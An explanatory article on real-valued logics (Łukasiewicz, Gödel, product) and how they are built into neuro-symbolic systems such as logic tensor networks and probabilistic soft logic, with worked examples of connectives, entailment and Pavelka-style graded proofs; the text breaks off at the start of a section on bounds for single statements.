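# Real-valued logics in neuro-symbolic systems: when a learned model can be trusted to perform logical inference

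## What is a real-valued logic, and what counts as correct inference in it?

In a real-valued logic, a statement can be true to a degree, expressed as a number between 0 (completely false) and 1 (completely true). The best-known family of these logics is fuzzy logic, which grew out of the study of vague words such as "tall" and "hot". AI researchers now also use real-valued logics to connect explicit rules to neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical weights. Systems that combine rules and learning in this way are called "neuro-symbolic".

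The idea is much older than AI. Fagin, Riegel and Gray (2020), in *Foundations of Reasoning with Uncertainty via Real-valued Logics*, trace it to George Boole's 19th-century logic, in which formulas have probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* entry, Jan Łukasiewicz and Alfred Tarski introduced a logic with intermediate truth values in 1930, Lotfi Zadeh added the theory of fuzzy sets in 1965, and a 1998 monograph by Petr Hájek made the subject a branch of mathematical logic.

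Neural networks need continuous truth values for two reasons. First, their outputs are graded. A network given a photograph may return 0.83 for "this is a cat" rather than a plain yes. Second, they learn by using gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would change the error, and a function that only jumps between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient. *Evaluating Relaxations of Logic for Neural Networks* (Medina Grespan, Gupta and Srikumar, 2021) describes the usual remedy, which is to replace each logical operation with a function on real numbers and train the network on the result.

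### Two-valued logic

Ordinary logic, here called two-valued logic, starts from atomic statements, which it does not break up further. Connectives such as "and", "or", "not" and "if-then" join them into formulas. An assignment makes each atomic statement true or false, and the truth value of every longer formula follows from the values of its parts. *Semantics of Propositional Logic*, a chapter on the website of the proof checker Lean, describes an assignment as a possible "state of the world". In the solution to its example, a murder puzzle, "Alice was in the bar" is true and "Alice was the killer" is false.

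Premises entail a conclusion if every assignment that makes all the premises true also makes the conclusion true. Take the premises "if Alice was the killer, she was in the bar" and "Alice was not in the bar". Of the four ways to assign true or false to "Alice was the killer" and "Alice was in the bar", only the one that makes both statements false makes both premises true. The premises therefore entail that Alice was not the killer. Entailment guarantees the conclusion only when all the premises are true. In the puzzle's actual solution Alice was in the bar, so the second premise is false and this entailment doesn't establish her innocence.

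Checking every assignment soon becomes laborious, so logicians use proof systems, which consist of axioms and rules for deriving new formulas from old ones. A proof system is sound if everything it derives is entailed, so that no derivation leads from true premises to a false conclusion, and complete if it can derive everything that is entailed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* entry informally describes soundness as not having too many deductions and completeness as having enough. Neither property is much use alone, since a system that derives nothing is sound and one that derives everything is complete.

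### Truth degrees and their connectives

A real-valued logic keeps this construction but changes the values. An assignment gives each atomic statement a truth degree, and each connective is a function that computes a compound statement's degree from the degrees of its parts. These functions must agree with two-valued logic when all inputs are 0 or 1, as the survey *From Statistical Relational to Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) points out for the standard fuzzy logics. Different logics define the functions differently for degrees between 0 and 1. Because the degree of a compound statement depends only on the degrees of its parts, a truth degree is not in general a probability.

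The choice of functions usually begins with "and". A t-norm, short for triangular norm, is a function for "and" whose result doesn't depend on the order or grouping of the inputs, never falls when an input rises, and equals x when x is combined with 1. Infinitely many functions qualify, but three are basic: the Łukasiewicz t-norm max(0, x+y−1), the minimum min(x, y), which belongs to Gödel logic, and the product xy. They are basic because every other continuous t-norm can be pieced together from them.

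Each of these t-norms determines a function for "if x then y", called its residuum. Its value is the largest z for which "x and z" is at most y. Suppose x is 0.7 and y is 0.6. In product logic the condition is 0.7z ≤ 0.6, so the largest z is about 0.86. In Łukasiewicz logic it is 0.7 + z − 1 ≤ 0.6, which gives 0.9. In Gödel logic it is min(0.7, z) ≤ 0.6, which gives 0.6. Whenever x is at most y, every z up to 1 meets the condition, so "if x then y" is fully true. The definition ensures that the degree of "x and (if x then y)" never exceeds the degree of y, which is what inference needs. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, checked with the proof assistant Rocq that all three logics satisfy the condition behind this definition.

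The table gives each formula, followed by its value at x = 0.6 and y = 0.7. The last row swaps the two inputs of "if-then" because the original order gives 1 in all three logics.

| Formula | Łukasiewicz | Gödel | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y (strong) | max(0, x+y−1): 0.3 | min(x, y): 0.6 | xy: 0.42 |
| x and y (weak) | min(x, y): 0.6 | min(x, y): 0.6 | min(x, y): 0.6 |
| x or y (strong) | min(1, x+y): 1 | max(x, y): 0.7 | x+y−xy: 0.88 |
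| x or y (weak) | max(x, y): 0.7 | max(x, y): 0.7 | max(x, y): 0.7 |
| not x | 1−x: 0.4 | 1 if x = 0, otherwise 0: 0 | 1 if x = 0, otherwise 0: 0 |
| if x then y | min(1, 1−x+y): 1 | 1 if x ≤ y, otherwise y: 1 | 1 if x ≤ y, otherwise y/x: 1 |
| if y then x | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.86 |

The table has two versions of "and" because two intuitions that agree in two-valued logic can give different results here. Weak conjunction takes the lower of its two inputs. Strong conjunction, the t-norm itself, can count how far both inputs fall short of full truth. In Łukasiewicz logic, for example, 0.6 falls short by 0.4 and 0.7 falls short by 0.3, and strong conjunction adds these shortfalls to get 0.7, which leaves a truth value of 0.3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy justifies the distinction by noting that a partly true hypothesis may lead to a different degree of truth when an argument uses it twice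 than when it uses it once. Strong conjunction always implies weak conjunction, but the converse can fail. In Gödel logic the two are the same function.

Negation also comes in two versions. One is 1−x. The other defines "not x" as "if x then 0", where 0 means completely false, and computes it with the residuum. In Łukasiewicz logic both versions give 1−x. In Gödel and product logic the second gives 0 whenever x is above 0, even if x is only 0.01. Many neuro-symbolic systems therefore use 1−x with every t-norm. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (d'Avila Garcez and Odense, 2025) presents that version and defines "if x then y" as "not x or y" instead of using the residuum.

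Rules usually cover many objects, so a logic also needs "for all" and "there exists". The standard reading makes the degree of "for all" the infimum (greatest lower bound) of the degrees of its instances, and the degree of "there exists" their supremum (least upper bound). Badia, Fagin and Noguera, in *New Foundations of Reasoning via Real-Valued First-Order Logics*, trace this convention to the logician Andrzej Mostowski. With three objects of degree 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, "for all" has degree 0.3 and "there exists" has degree 0.9. A single bad instance among a million good ones therefore sets the degree of a universal rule. With infinitely many objects, a bound may not be the degree of any object. If the degrees run 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, "there exists" is fully true although no object fully satisfies the statement.

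"For all" behaves like a long weak conjunction, and replacing it with a strong one changes the result a lot. If ten statements each have degree 0.9, their weak conjunction is the minimum, 0.9. Their strong conjunction in Łukasiewicz logic is 0, because each statement falls 0.1 short of 1 and the ten shortfalls add up to 1.

### Which familiar laws fail

When a logic allows intermediate degrees of truth, some laws of two-valued logic fail, and which ones fail depends on the logic. The next table shows the values of four of these laws at A = 0.6 and B = 0.7, using strong "and", strong "or" and negation defined as "implies 0".

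| Law | Value the law requires | Łukasiewicz | Gödel | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or not A (excluded middle) | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A and A equals A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Not not A equals A (double negation) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Not A or B equals "if A then B" | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Of the four laws in the table, Łukasiewicz logic satisfies all except "A and A equals A", Gödel logic satisfies only that one, and product logic satisfies none. *Logical Neural Networks* (2020), which introduced networks whose neurons compute connectives, also notes that, of the three, only Łukasiewicz logic equates "if x then y" with "not x or y", and only Gödel logic makes "x and x" equal to x. Affeldt and colleagues proved in Rocq that double negation fails in Gödel and product logic and that "A and A equals A" fails in Łukasiewicz and product logic. To refute these laws, they needed a statement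 that is neither fully true nor fully false, so they used the equation 1 = 2, which has degree 2/3 on their scale for comparing numbers.

The entry for excluded middle in Łukasiewicz logic depends on the strong "or". With the weak "or", "A or not A" is max(0.6, 0.4), which is 0.6, so the law fails there too. The weak form of the law fails under every t-norm, and it is what separates these logics from ordinary two-valued logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a basic proof system that all three logics extend, and adding weak excluded middle to that system produces two-valued logic.

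Published results on these laws can seem to contradict each other, usually because they use different connectives. Medina Grespan and colleagues scored each law by averaging its degree over all possible degrees of its atomic statements, so a law that always holds scores 1. Excluded middle scored 1 in Łukasiewicz logic, 0.83 in product logic and 0.75 in Gödel logic. Double negation scored 1 in product logic with the residuum, although Affeldt and colleagues refuted it in that logic. Both results are correct, because Medina Grespan and colleagues used 1−x for negation throughout, and taking 1−x twice always returns x.

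That repair can make a contradiction partly true. With "not" defined as "implies 0", "A and not A" is always completely false under the strong "and". If "not" is 1−x instead and A is 0.6, "A and not A" has degree 0.4 in Gödel logic and 0.24 in product logic.

The choice of "if-then" matters as much. In the Gödel variant that Medina Grespan and colleagues tested, "if A then B" means "not A or B". This variant scored only 0.75 on "A if and only if A and A", although the two sides always have the same degree in Gödel logic. This happens because, under this reading, even "if A then A" can be less than fully true. At A = 0.6, its degree is max(0.4, 0.6), or 0.6. The residuum makes "if A then A" fully true for every A. To know which laws a system obeys, one therefore has to know all of its connectives, not just its t-norm.

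### Carrying full truth, and why it is too little

Soundness and completeness are defined in terms of entailment, which can itself be defined in more than one way when truth comes in degrees. Traditionally, an assignment satisfies a formula if it gives the formula degree 1, and premises entail a conclusion if every assignment that satisfies all the premises also satisfies the conclusion.

For this notion of correct inference, Łukasiewicz, Gödel and product logic each have a sound proof system that is complete for any finite set of premises, as long as formulas contain no quantifiers. Each system adds a few axioms to the same ten, and the only rule of inference is modus ponens: from A and "if A then B", infer B. For instance, adding "if A, then A and A" with the strong "and" yields Gödel logic.

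The restriction to finitely many premises is unavoidable in Łukasiewicz logic, as Fagin and colleagues explain with an example. One premise is that A has a degree below 1. An endless list of further premises is that "if B then A", "if B then A and A", "if B then A and A and A" and so on are all fully true. Each extra copy of A lowers the degree of the conjunction by the difference between A and 1, until it reaches 0. If A is 0.9, ten copies are enough. B can be no truer than the conjunction, so the premises together entail that B is 0. But a proof has finitely many steps, so it can use only finitely many premises. If those premises include at most a hundred copies of A, then A could be 0.995, the conjunction of a hundred copies would be 0.5, and B could be 0.5 too. The same problem arises for any finite number of copies, so no sound proof can establish that B is 0.

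A more basic difficulty is that the traditional guarantee applies only when the premises are exactly 1, so it almost never applies to a network whose premises are nearly all below 1. In Łukasiewicz logic, A entails "A and A" in the traditional sense, because if A is 1 then "A and A" is 1. But if the network gives A the degree 0.83, "A and A" has degree 0.66, and if it gives A the degree 0.4, "A and A" is 0, or completely false. The inference is still valid by the traditional standard, because a premise of degree 0.4 does not count as satisfied. Badia and colleagues make the same complaint, that this notion of consequence "disregards almost all of the rich structure of truth values".

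Lowering the threshold for truth from 1 to 0.8 does not work well with a t-norm. Two statements of degree 0.83 would both count as true, but their strong conjunction would not, because its degree is 0.66 in Łukasiewicz logic and 0.69 in product logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects the special role of the value 1 with the requirement that combining x with 1 gives x. Logicians have studied logics with a lower threshold, but those replace the t-norm with a different kind of "and".

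The connectives contain more information than is used in the traditional notion of consequence. The degree of "x and (if x then y)" never exceeds the degree of y, so the degrees of a premise and a rule together guarantee a minimum degree for the conclusion. If A has degree 0.83 and "if A then B" has degree 0.9, B has a degree of at least 0.73 in Łukasiewicz logic, about 0.75 in product logic and 0.83 in Gödel logic. If A has degree 0.4 and the rule stays at 0.9, these minimums fall to 0.3, 0.36 and 0.4.

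Over long chains of inference, these small differences become large. The standard example is the sorites paradox. The number 10 to the power of 100 is huge, and if a number is huge then so is the number just below it, so by repeated modus ponens 0 is huge. A fuzzy logician can answer that the second premise is only almost true. Suppose it has degree 0.99 and is applied a hundred times to a fully true starting point. In Łukasiewicz logic, each step lowers the guaranteed degree by 0.01, so it falls to 0. In product logic it falls to about 0.37. In Gödel logic, which takes the minimum, it stays at 0.99 however long the chain is, so this answer does not resolve the paradox there. Someone who builds a system that chains many uncertain rules has to decide which of these behaviours is right for the task, and cannot settle that with a theorem about any single logic.

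A theory of inference for networks should therefore specify which degrees of truth the conclusion can have, given those of the premises. Fagin and colleagues developed multi-dimensional sentences for this purpose. Each one lists several formulas and the combinations of degrees they may take.

### Three things that trust requires

Suppose a neuro-symbolic system is given a photograph, and its neural network assigns "this is a cat" a degree of 0.83. The system also has a rule, with degree 0.9, that cats are animals. From these, it concludes that "this is an animal" has a degree of at least 0.73. Whether we should trust that figure depends on three separate things.

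For the logic to be correct, its rules of inference must be sound for the connectives the system uses. For example, treating "A and A" as equivalent to A is correct in Gödel logic but a serious mistake in Łukasiewicz logic. Proofs of soundness and completeness can settle whether the logic is correct.

Correct inference also requires that the program or network actually implement the logic. A search may stop before finding the best bound, and a trained network may not compute the intended connectives. d'Avila Garcez and Odense discuss networks whose designers set the weights by hand to implement a given set of rules. These constructions come with soundness proofs, but training on data changes the weights, and there is then no mathematical guarantee that the network still implements the rules.

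The degrees that enter the inference must also be right. If the photograph shows a garden chair, a correct algorithm for a correct logic will still infer 0.73 for "animal" from 0.83 for "cat". A network can obey the rule and still give wrong degrees. If it gives "cat" the degree 0 for every photograph, "if this is a cat, it is an animal" is always fully true, because "if 0 then y" is always 1. d'Avila Garcez and Odense mention a subtler problem called a reasoning shortcut, in which a network interprets its symbols in a way that satisfies all the rules but is not what its designers intended. Proofs about the logic and checks of the algorithm cannot expose such errors, because both take the incoming degrees as given.

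## How are these logics built into neural networks?

Suppose an alarm should sound exactly when there is a burglary or an earthquake, and a system has to detect these events with a video camera and a seismic sensor. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to contrast two designs. In the first, engineers train separate networks for "burglary", "earthquake" and "alarm", and add a penalty during training whenever the three outputs break the rule, which makes violations less likely but still possible. In the second, they train networks only for "burglary" and "earthquake" and use the rule to compute "alarm" from those two outputs, so the alarm always agrees with the rule.

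Logic can be added to the training loss, which training minimizes, as a penalty for breaking rules. It can also be built into an output layer that computes a rule's conclusion. A third option is an energy function, which scores every assignment of truth degrees so that the system can pick the best one at each prediction. Logic can also be built into the neurons themselves, if each neuron computes a connective.

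| Where the logic sits | Example | When the rules act | Can a prediction break a rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Logic tensor networks | Mainly during training | Yes |
| Energy function | Probabilistic soft logic | At each prediction | Yes, at a cost |
| Neurons | Logical neural networks | During training and prediction | Depends on whether training preserves the connectives |
| Output layer | DeepProbLog, which runs a probabilistic logic program on network outputs | During training and prediction | No, if the layer enforces the rule |

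In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) explain that systems like DeepProbLog give probability zero to any label that the rules exclude. A network trained with a loss that penalizes rule violations may still break the rules on new data, even if it reaches zero penalty on its training data.

### Logic tensor networks: rules in the training loss

*Logic Tensor Networks* (Serafini and d'Avila Garcez, 2016) introduced the best-known system that uses truth degrees in the loss. Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues extended it in *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020).

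The system first connects logical symbols to numbers, a step called grounding. (Logicians also use this word for replacing a rule's variables with named objects.) Each object becomes a list of numbers, or vector. A photograph's vector may contain its pixel values, and a person's may contain numbers that the system learns. Each predicate, such as "smokes" or "is a friend of", becomes a neural network that takes one or more vectors and returns a truth degree. The 2016 version used neural tensor networks, but any network with an output between 0 and 1 works.

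Connectives then combine these degrees. The 2020 version normally uses the strong "and" and "or" of product logic, but computes "not" as 1−x. It defines "if x then y" as "not x or y", which gives 1−x+xy instead of the residuum.

The quantifiers depart further from standard real-valued logic. Instead of the lowest degree among the n instances u₁, …, uₙ, "for all" takes the value

1 − ( ((1−u₁)ᵖ + … + (1−uₙ)ᵖ) / n )^(1/p).

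This formula averages how far the instances fall short of 1. With p = 1, the result is the ordinary average of the degrees. As p grows, the lowest degrees count for more and the result approaches the minimum. "There exists" uses a similar average of the degrees themselves, which approaches the maximum as p grows.

Take the rule "every smoker's friend smokes" and three people, Ann, Bob and Cara. Suppose the networks give "smokes" degree 0.9 for Ann, 0.6 for Bob and 0.1 for Cara. Ann and Bob are friends to degree 1, Bob and Cara to degree 0.5, and all other pairs to degree 0. For Ann and Bob, "Ann smokes and Bob is her friend" has degree 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the rule has degree 1 − 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64. The rule covers nine ordered pairs, including each person paired with themselves.

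| x, y | x smokes | x and y are friends | y smokes | Degree of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Bob | 0.9 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Bob, Ann | 0.6 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.94 |
| Bob, Cara | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.73 |
| Cara, Bob | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.98 |
| The other five pairs | | 0 | | 1 |

The rule as a whole scores 0.92 with p = 1, 0.85 with p = 2 and 0.74 with p = 6. The minimum would be 0.64.

A knowledge base usually contains several rules and facts, and the same kind of average combines their scores. If it also contains "Ann smokes" and "Cara does not smoke", each with degree 0.9, the overall satisfaction with p = 2 is 0.88. The loss is 1 minus this satisfaction, or 0.12. Training adjusts the networks and the learned vectors to reduce the loss.

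Training can raise the rule's score in several ways, and the system learns nothing about smoking from some of them. Raising the truth degree of "Bob smokes" from 0.6 to 0.8 lifts the score from 0.85 to 0.86. Lowering the truth degree of "Bob and Cara are friends" from 0.5 to 0 lifts it to 0.88. Unless the data settle whether Bob and Cara are friends, the second change lowers the loss more, even if they are friends.

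The averaging also weakens what we can infer from a universal rule. In standard real-valued logic, if "everyone smokes" has degree 0.9, then "Ann smokes" has a degree of at least 0.9. With the averaging quantifier and p = 2, "everyone smokes" has degree 0.9 when Ann smokes to degree 0 and the other 99 people smoke to degree 1. Irrelevant cases can also raise a rule's degree. If a fourth person with no friends joins Ann, Bob and Cara, seven new pairs satisfy the rule trivially and its degree rises from 0.85 to 0.89, although the existing violations remain.

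This tolerance often helps learning, because real data contain exceptions. Serafini and d'Avila Garcez tested their system on 14 people in two groups. They supplied everyone's smoking habits and some friendships, but gave data on cancer only for the first group. Their rules included "smoking causes cancer", although two smokers in the first group did not have it. In two-valued logic, such premises contradict each other and entail everything. Training produced a compromise in which "smoking causes cancer" had degree 0.77 and the other rules were above 0.9. The trained system also predicted cancer for the smokers i and n in the second group.

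When Serafini and d'Avila Garcez left the rules out, the system still filled in missing friendships. It predicted that g was a friend of b partly because it had learned similar vectors for g and c. This was a generalisation from similarity, which neural networks are good at, and the premises did not entail it.

Rules can make learning much more efficient. Badreddine and colleagues trained a system to add two handwritten digits, giving it only pairs of images and their sums. With 3,000 training examples, it reached 93% accuracy, against 71% for a network without the rule of addition. With 30,000 examples, the accuracies were 98% and 96%. These figures are averages over the best 10 of 15 runs, because the optimiser got stuck at the start in about one run in five. Badreddine and colleagues found that setting p = 1 for "there exists" worked well for training, but they warn that the resulting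 satisfaction value is not meaningful for reasoning.

*Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) applies this approach to business processes such as loan applications, using the same averaging quantifiers.

### Probabilistic soft logic: rules in an energy function

Probabilistic soft logic, which Stephen Bach and colleagues set out in 2017, uses rules to help choose truth degrees at prediction time. Given the known degrees, it looks for values of the unknown ones that violate the weighted rules as little as possible. It uses the connectives of Łukasiewicz logic, which turn each rule into a simple penalty.

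For the same rule applied to Ann and Bob, let a be the degree of truth of "Ann smokes", f that of "Ann and Bob are friends", and b that of "Bob smokes".

1. "Ann smokes and they are friends" has degree max(0, a+f−1).
2. The whole rule has degree min(1, 1 − max(0, a+f−1) + b).
3. It therefore falls short of full truth by max(0, a+f−1−b).

The last expression is a hinge loss. It is 0 when Bob's degree is high enough and grows linearly as the degree falls below that point. If a is 0.9 and f is 1, the penalty is max(0, 0.9−b), which is 0 once b reaches 0.9.

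The energy is the sum of these penalties, each multiplied by a non-negative weight that reflects the rule's importance. A hinge is the larger of two linear functions, so it is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is also convex, and the allowed values, between 0 and 1 for each unknown degree, form a convex set. Prediction is therefore a convex problem, in which every local minimum is also a global minimum.

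The product connectives of logic tensor networks don't have this property. With f = 1, their version of the rule falls short by a(1−b). This shortfall is 0 when a and b are both 0 or both 1, but 0.25 when both are 0.5. The Łukasiewicz shortfall is 0 at all three points.

Whether a rule's penalty is convex depends on the form of the rule as well as on the logic. The derivation works for rules with "and" in the if-part and "or" in the then-part. If the then-part is a strong conjunction, the penalty can be non-convex.

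An energy function can also include the output of a neural network. Badreddine and colleagues describe one such system, Deep Logic Models, which weighs the rules against the squared distance from the network's predictions. Suppose a network gives "Bob smokes" only 0.2, while Ann's degree is still 0.9 and the two are certainly friends. With the Łukasiewicz penalty and a rule weight of w, the system would minimise

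w · max(0, 0.9−b) + ½(b−0.2)².

The answer depends on the weight w as well as on the logic. If w is 0.5, the best value of b is 0.7, which leaves the rule partly broken. If w is 1, the best value is 0.9 and the rule is fully true.

This flexibility requires more computing time. A trained logic tensor network evaluates a formula in one pass, but an energy-based system has to solve an optimisation problem for every prediction, which Badreddine and colleagues note may become prohibitive when there are many objects. The penalty is convex in the truth degrees, which makes this problem easier to solve, but it is generally not convex in the neural network's weights, so training the network does not get the same benefit.

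NeuPSL (neural probabilistic soft logic) combines neural networks with these soft rules. *Defining Neurosymbolic AI* (De Smet and De Raedt, 2025) describes it as a probability distribution over all assignments of truth degrees. The probability density of an assignment is proportional to e raised to the weighted sum of the rules' truth degrees. Since each rule's degree is 1 minus its hinge penalty, the most probable assignment has the lowest energy.

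### Three meanings of "inference"

Researchers use "inference" for at least three different operations in these systems. The example of Ann and Bob, with Łukasiewicz connectives, shows how they differ. Ann smokes to degree 0.9, and she and Bob are friends to degree 1.

- Evaluation computes the degree of a formula from degrees that are already known. If "Bob smokes" is 0.6, the rule has degree 0.7.
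- Fitting chooses the unknown degrees that best satisfy the rules. If Bob's degree is unknown, any value from 0.9 to 1 makes the rule fully true.
- Deduction establishes what holds in every assignment that satisfies the premises. If the rule has a degree of at least 0.95, Bob's degree must be at least 0.85.

Only deduction corresponds to entailment. A fitted assignment shows that the premises and a conclusion can hold together, but another assignment may satisfy the premises equally well and make the conclusion false.

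De Smet and De Raedt proposed a general definition of neuro-symbolic inference. It uses a logic function, which gives the value of a formula under an assignment, and a belief function, which gives each assignment a weight. Inference multiplies the two values for each assignment and sums the products, or integrates if there are infinitely many assignments.

Logic tensor networks are a special case in which all the weight goes to the one assignment the networks compute, so the integral reduces to evaluating the formula once. NeuPSL spreads the weight over many assignments, so the integral gives an expected truth degree. Fitting doesn't match the definition directly because, as De Smet and De Raedt acknowledge, finding the most likely assignment requires an added maximisation step.

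A rule's expected degree of truth can be far from its degree in the best-fitting assignments. Suppose only Bob's degree is unknown and the rule has weight 1. The rule is fully true in the best-fitting assignments, but its expected degree is about 0.67, because assignments with a low degree for Bob still have considerable probability.

Deduction is also hard to express as an average, because a single counterexample refutes an entailment. For example, "A or B" does not entail A, because A can be 0 while B is 1. With the product "or", "A or B" is fully true only when A or B is exactly 1. These assignments lie along two edges of the square that represents all pairs of truth degrees. The edges have no area, so an ordinary integral over the square would miss the counterexample.

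Derkinderen and colleagues turned the definition into a programming framework, DeepLog. It breaks a system into functions that assign values to formulas using two-valued, probabilistic or real-valued logic. An engineer can replace one logic with another without changing the rest of the program. This makes the choice of logic explicit, which helps in checking whether a system's rules are sound. But Derkinderen and colleagues caution that treating fuzzy logic as a continuous version of two-valued logic leaves "weaker connections to the original Boolean theory", particularly when a system chains several steps.

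### Can logic tensor networks deduce?

Bianchi and Hitzler (2019), in *On the Capabilities of Logic Tensor Networks for Deductive Reasoning*, tested the original system on two small problems whose correct answers they could work out by hand. The first was a taxonomy of 25 classes. The system received the direct links, such as "cat is a subclass of feline", and rules such as "if a is a subclass of b and b of c, then a is a subclass of c". It then had to determine which classes were subclasses of which.

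The best network satisfied its knowledge base to degree 0.99, yet it found only 55 of the 81 true links and added 36 false ones. Its F1 score, which combines these two kinds of error and equals 1 for perfect answers, was 0.64, but 0.51 on links that were not in the input. Its overall accuracy was 89%, but always answering "no" would have given 85%.

The second problem was a family tree with 17 people, in which the system had to infer ancestors from parents. Its F1 score was 0.77, and 0.62 on ancestors more than one generation away. When Bianchi and Hitzler added two rules, these scores rose to 0.85 and 0.72. One of the new rules, that a parent's parent is an ancestor, already followed from the original rules, so a complete deductive system would have inferred nothing new from it.

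Averaging partly explains how a system can satisfy its premises so well and still give so many wrong answers. The rule about chains of subclasses covers 25³, or 15,625, combinations of classes. Under a plain average, which the best network used, the rule could score 0.99 even if about 156 combinations violated it completely.

The false links have another cause. The network often predicted that cats were a subclass of birds, and Bianchi and Hitzler suggest that the knowledge base lacked the information to rule this out. No rule made the two classes separate, so an assignment in which cats are birds can satisfy every premise, and the network may have found a good fit. The mistake is to treat a statement as entailed by the premises because it is true in one fitted assignment.

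Badreddine and colleagues addressed this mistake in 2020. They defined a conclusion as following from a knowledge base if the conclusion is satisfied to at least degree q whenever the knowledge base is, for a threshold q between ½ and 1. They then compared two ways of testing whether a conclusion follows, using the example of whether "A or B" entails A.

The simpler way to test whether "A or B" entails A is to train the system to satisfy "A or B" and then check A's degree of truth. In all ten runs, A and B started at 0 and training raised them together to 1, so the method gave the wrong answer, that A follows. The alternative is to search for a counterexample by lowering A's degree of truth as far as possible, with a heavy penalty if "A or B" drops below a threshold, here 0.95. This search found a counterexample with A at 0 and B at 1, and so correctly rejected the entailment.

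A counterexample found by such a search is conclusive, because anyone can evaluate the formulas and confirm it. Failing to find one is only weak evidence that the conclusion follows, since a gradient search may stop before reaching a counterexample that exists. In that case, Badreddine and colleagues' system assumes, without proof, that the conclusion follows.

Their definition of consequence also has the problem with averages. Consider a knowledge base of 500 unrelated facts, scored with p = 2. If one fact is completely false and the others are completely true, the overall satisfaction is still about 0.955. With a threshold of 0.95, the knowledge base therefore does not entail the false fact, whereas in any ordinary logic a set of premises entails each of its members.

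These tests date from 2019 and 2020, and Bianchi and Hitzler noted that a newer version of the software already scored slightly better. More recently, Marconato and colleagues assessed prediction rather than deduction, but found related weaknesses. Logic tensor networks are more prone to local minima than systems that use probabilistic logic, and they can produce predictions that violate the rules. Two formulas that are equivalent in two-valued logic can lead to different training losses. For some problems, the best-scoring assignments do not correspond to any solution in two-valued logic.

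De Smet and De Raedt give the example of a rule that happiness requires a coffee or a publication. In Łukasiewicz logic, if "coffee" and "publication" each have a truth value of 0.5, the values add up to 1, so the rule is fully satisfied even when "happiness" has a truth value of 1. In two-valued logic, at least one of the two would have to be true.

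## What can be proved to follow from partly true premises?

Proving that a conclusion follows requires rules of proof that work for premises that are true only to a degree, such as 0.8, as well as for fully true ones. Logicians have had such rules for Łukasiewicz logic since the 1970s. In 2024, Fagin and colleagues published a proof system that covers all the common fuzzy logics, and proved that it is sound and complete for any finite set of premises.

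### Proofs that carry a degree

In three papers published in 1979, the Czech mathematician Jan Pavelka paired the formula on each line of a proof with a number, which is a lower bound on the formula's truth degree. The main rule is a graded form of modus ponens. If A has a degree of at least a, and "if A then B" has a degree of at least b, then B has a degree of at least max(0, a+b−1). For example, lower bounds of 0.8 and 0.9 on the premises give a lower bound of 0.7 on B.

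Novák (1990), in *On the Syntactico-Semantical Completeness of First-Order Fuzzy Logic*, extended Pavelka's system to formulas with quantifiers. He pointed out that a proof that B is at least 0.7 doesn't rule out a better proof that B is at least 0.9. Pavelka had therefore defined the provability degree of a formula as the supremum of the bounds that its proofs establish. The formula's validity degree is the infimum of the degrees it takes in the assignments that satisfy the premises. Pavelka's completeness theorem states that these two degrees are always equal in Łukasiewicz logic.

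The theorem holds even for infinitely many premises, because it only requires the provable bounds to come arbitrarily close to the right number. Suppose the premises are that A is at least 1/2, at least 2/3, at least 3/4 and so on. Together they imply that A is 1. Each proof uses only finitely many premises and so establishes a bound below 1, but the supremum of these bounds is 1.

Novák notes that this kind of completeness is impossible unless "if-then" is continuous, which for truth degrees between 0 and 1 leaves only Łukasiewicz logic, up to a relabelling of the degrees. Gödel and product logic, for example, fail when the premises are that B is at most 1/2, at most 1/3, at most 1/4 and so on. Together these premises force B to be 0, so "not B" is fully true and its validity degree is 1. But a proof can use only finitely many of them, which allows B to be slightly above 0. In both logics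 "not B" is then 0, so no sound proof can give it a positive degree, and its provability degree is 0. In Łukasiewicz logic "not B" is 1−B, so the proofs give it degrees of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, which approach the validity degree of 1. *A Note on Axiomatizations of Pavelka-style Complete Fuzzy Logics* reports that for some of the other logics, adding rules that take infinitely many premises at once can restore the match between the two degrees.

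Petr Hájek simplified Pavelka's system in the 1990s by moving the degrees into the formulas themselves. His rational Pavelka logic adds a constant for every rational number between 0 and 1. The formula "if 0.8 then A" is fully true exactly when A is at least 0.8, and "if A then 0.9" is fully true exactly when A is at most 0.9. Bookkeeping axioms specify how the constants combine. One of them makes "if 0.7 then 0.6" equivalent to 0.9. Ordinary modus ponens is then the only rule of inference. Hájek regarded a formula with a degree attached as "just another notation" for an implication from a constant. Haniková (2021), in *Rational Pavelka logic*, shows in detail how to translate proofs between his system and one with a degree on every line.

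Hájek also proved a stronger result for finitely many premises. If they entail that A is at least 0.7, a single proof establishes exactly that bound, without a supremum. Cignoli, Esteva and Godo, in *On Łukasiewicz logic with truth constants*, extended the result to languages that include constants for irrational numbers, as long as the constants are countable.

For Łukasiewicz logic, proofs from partly true premises were well understood long before neuro-symbolic systems needed them. In 2020, Fagin and colleagues described their work as the first foundations for inference with intermediate truth values. In the published abstract, they made the more careful claim that it covers a larger class of logics than earlier work had.

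Rational Pavelka logic also limits what a premise can express. A premise can place a formula's degree in a closed interval with rational endpoints, or in a union of such intervals. Badia and colleagues write that it is not clear whether the logic can express membership in an arbitrary set. For some sets it cannot. For example, no formula can express that A is below 1, because all the connectives are continuous, so a formula that is fully true when A is 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on is also fully true when A is 1.

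### Why bounds on single statements are not enough

Suppose we know that "A or B" has a degree of exactly 0.5. What does this tell us about A and B?

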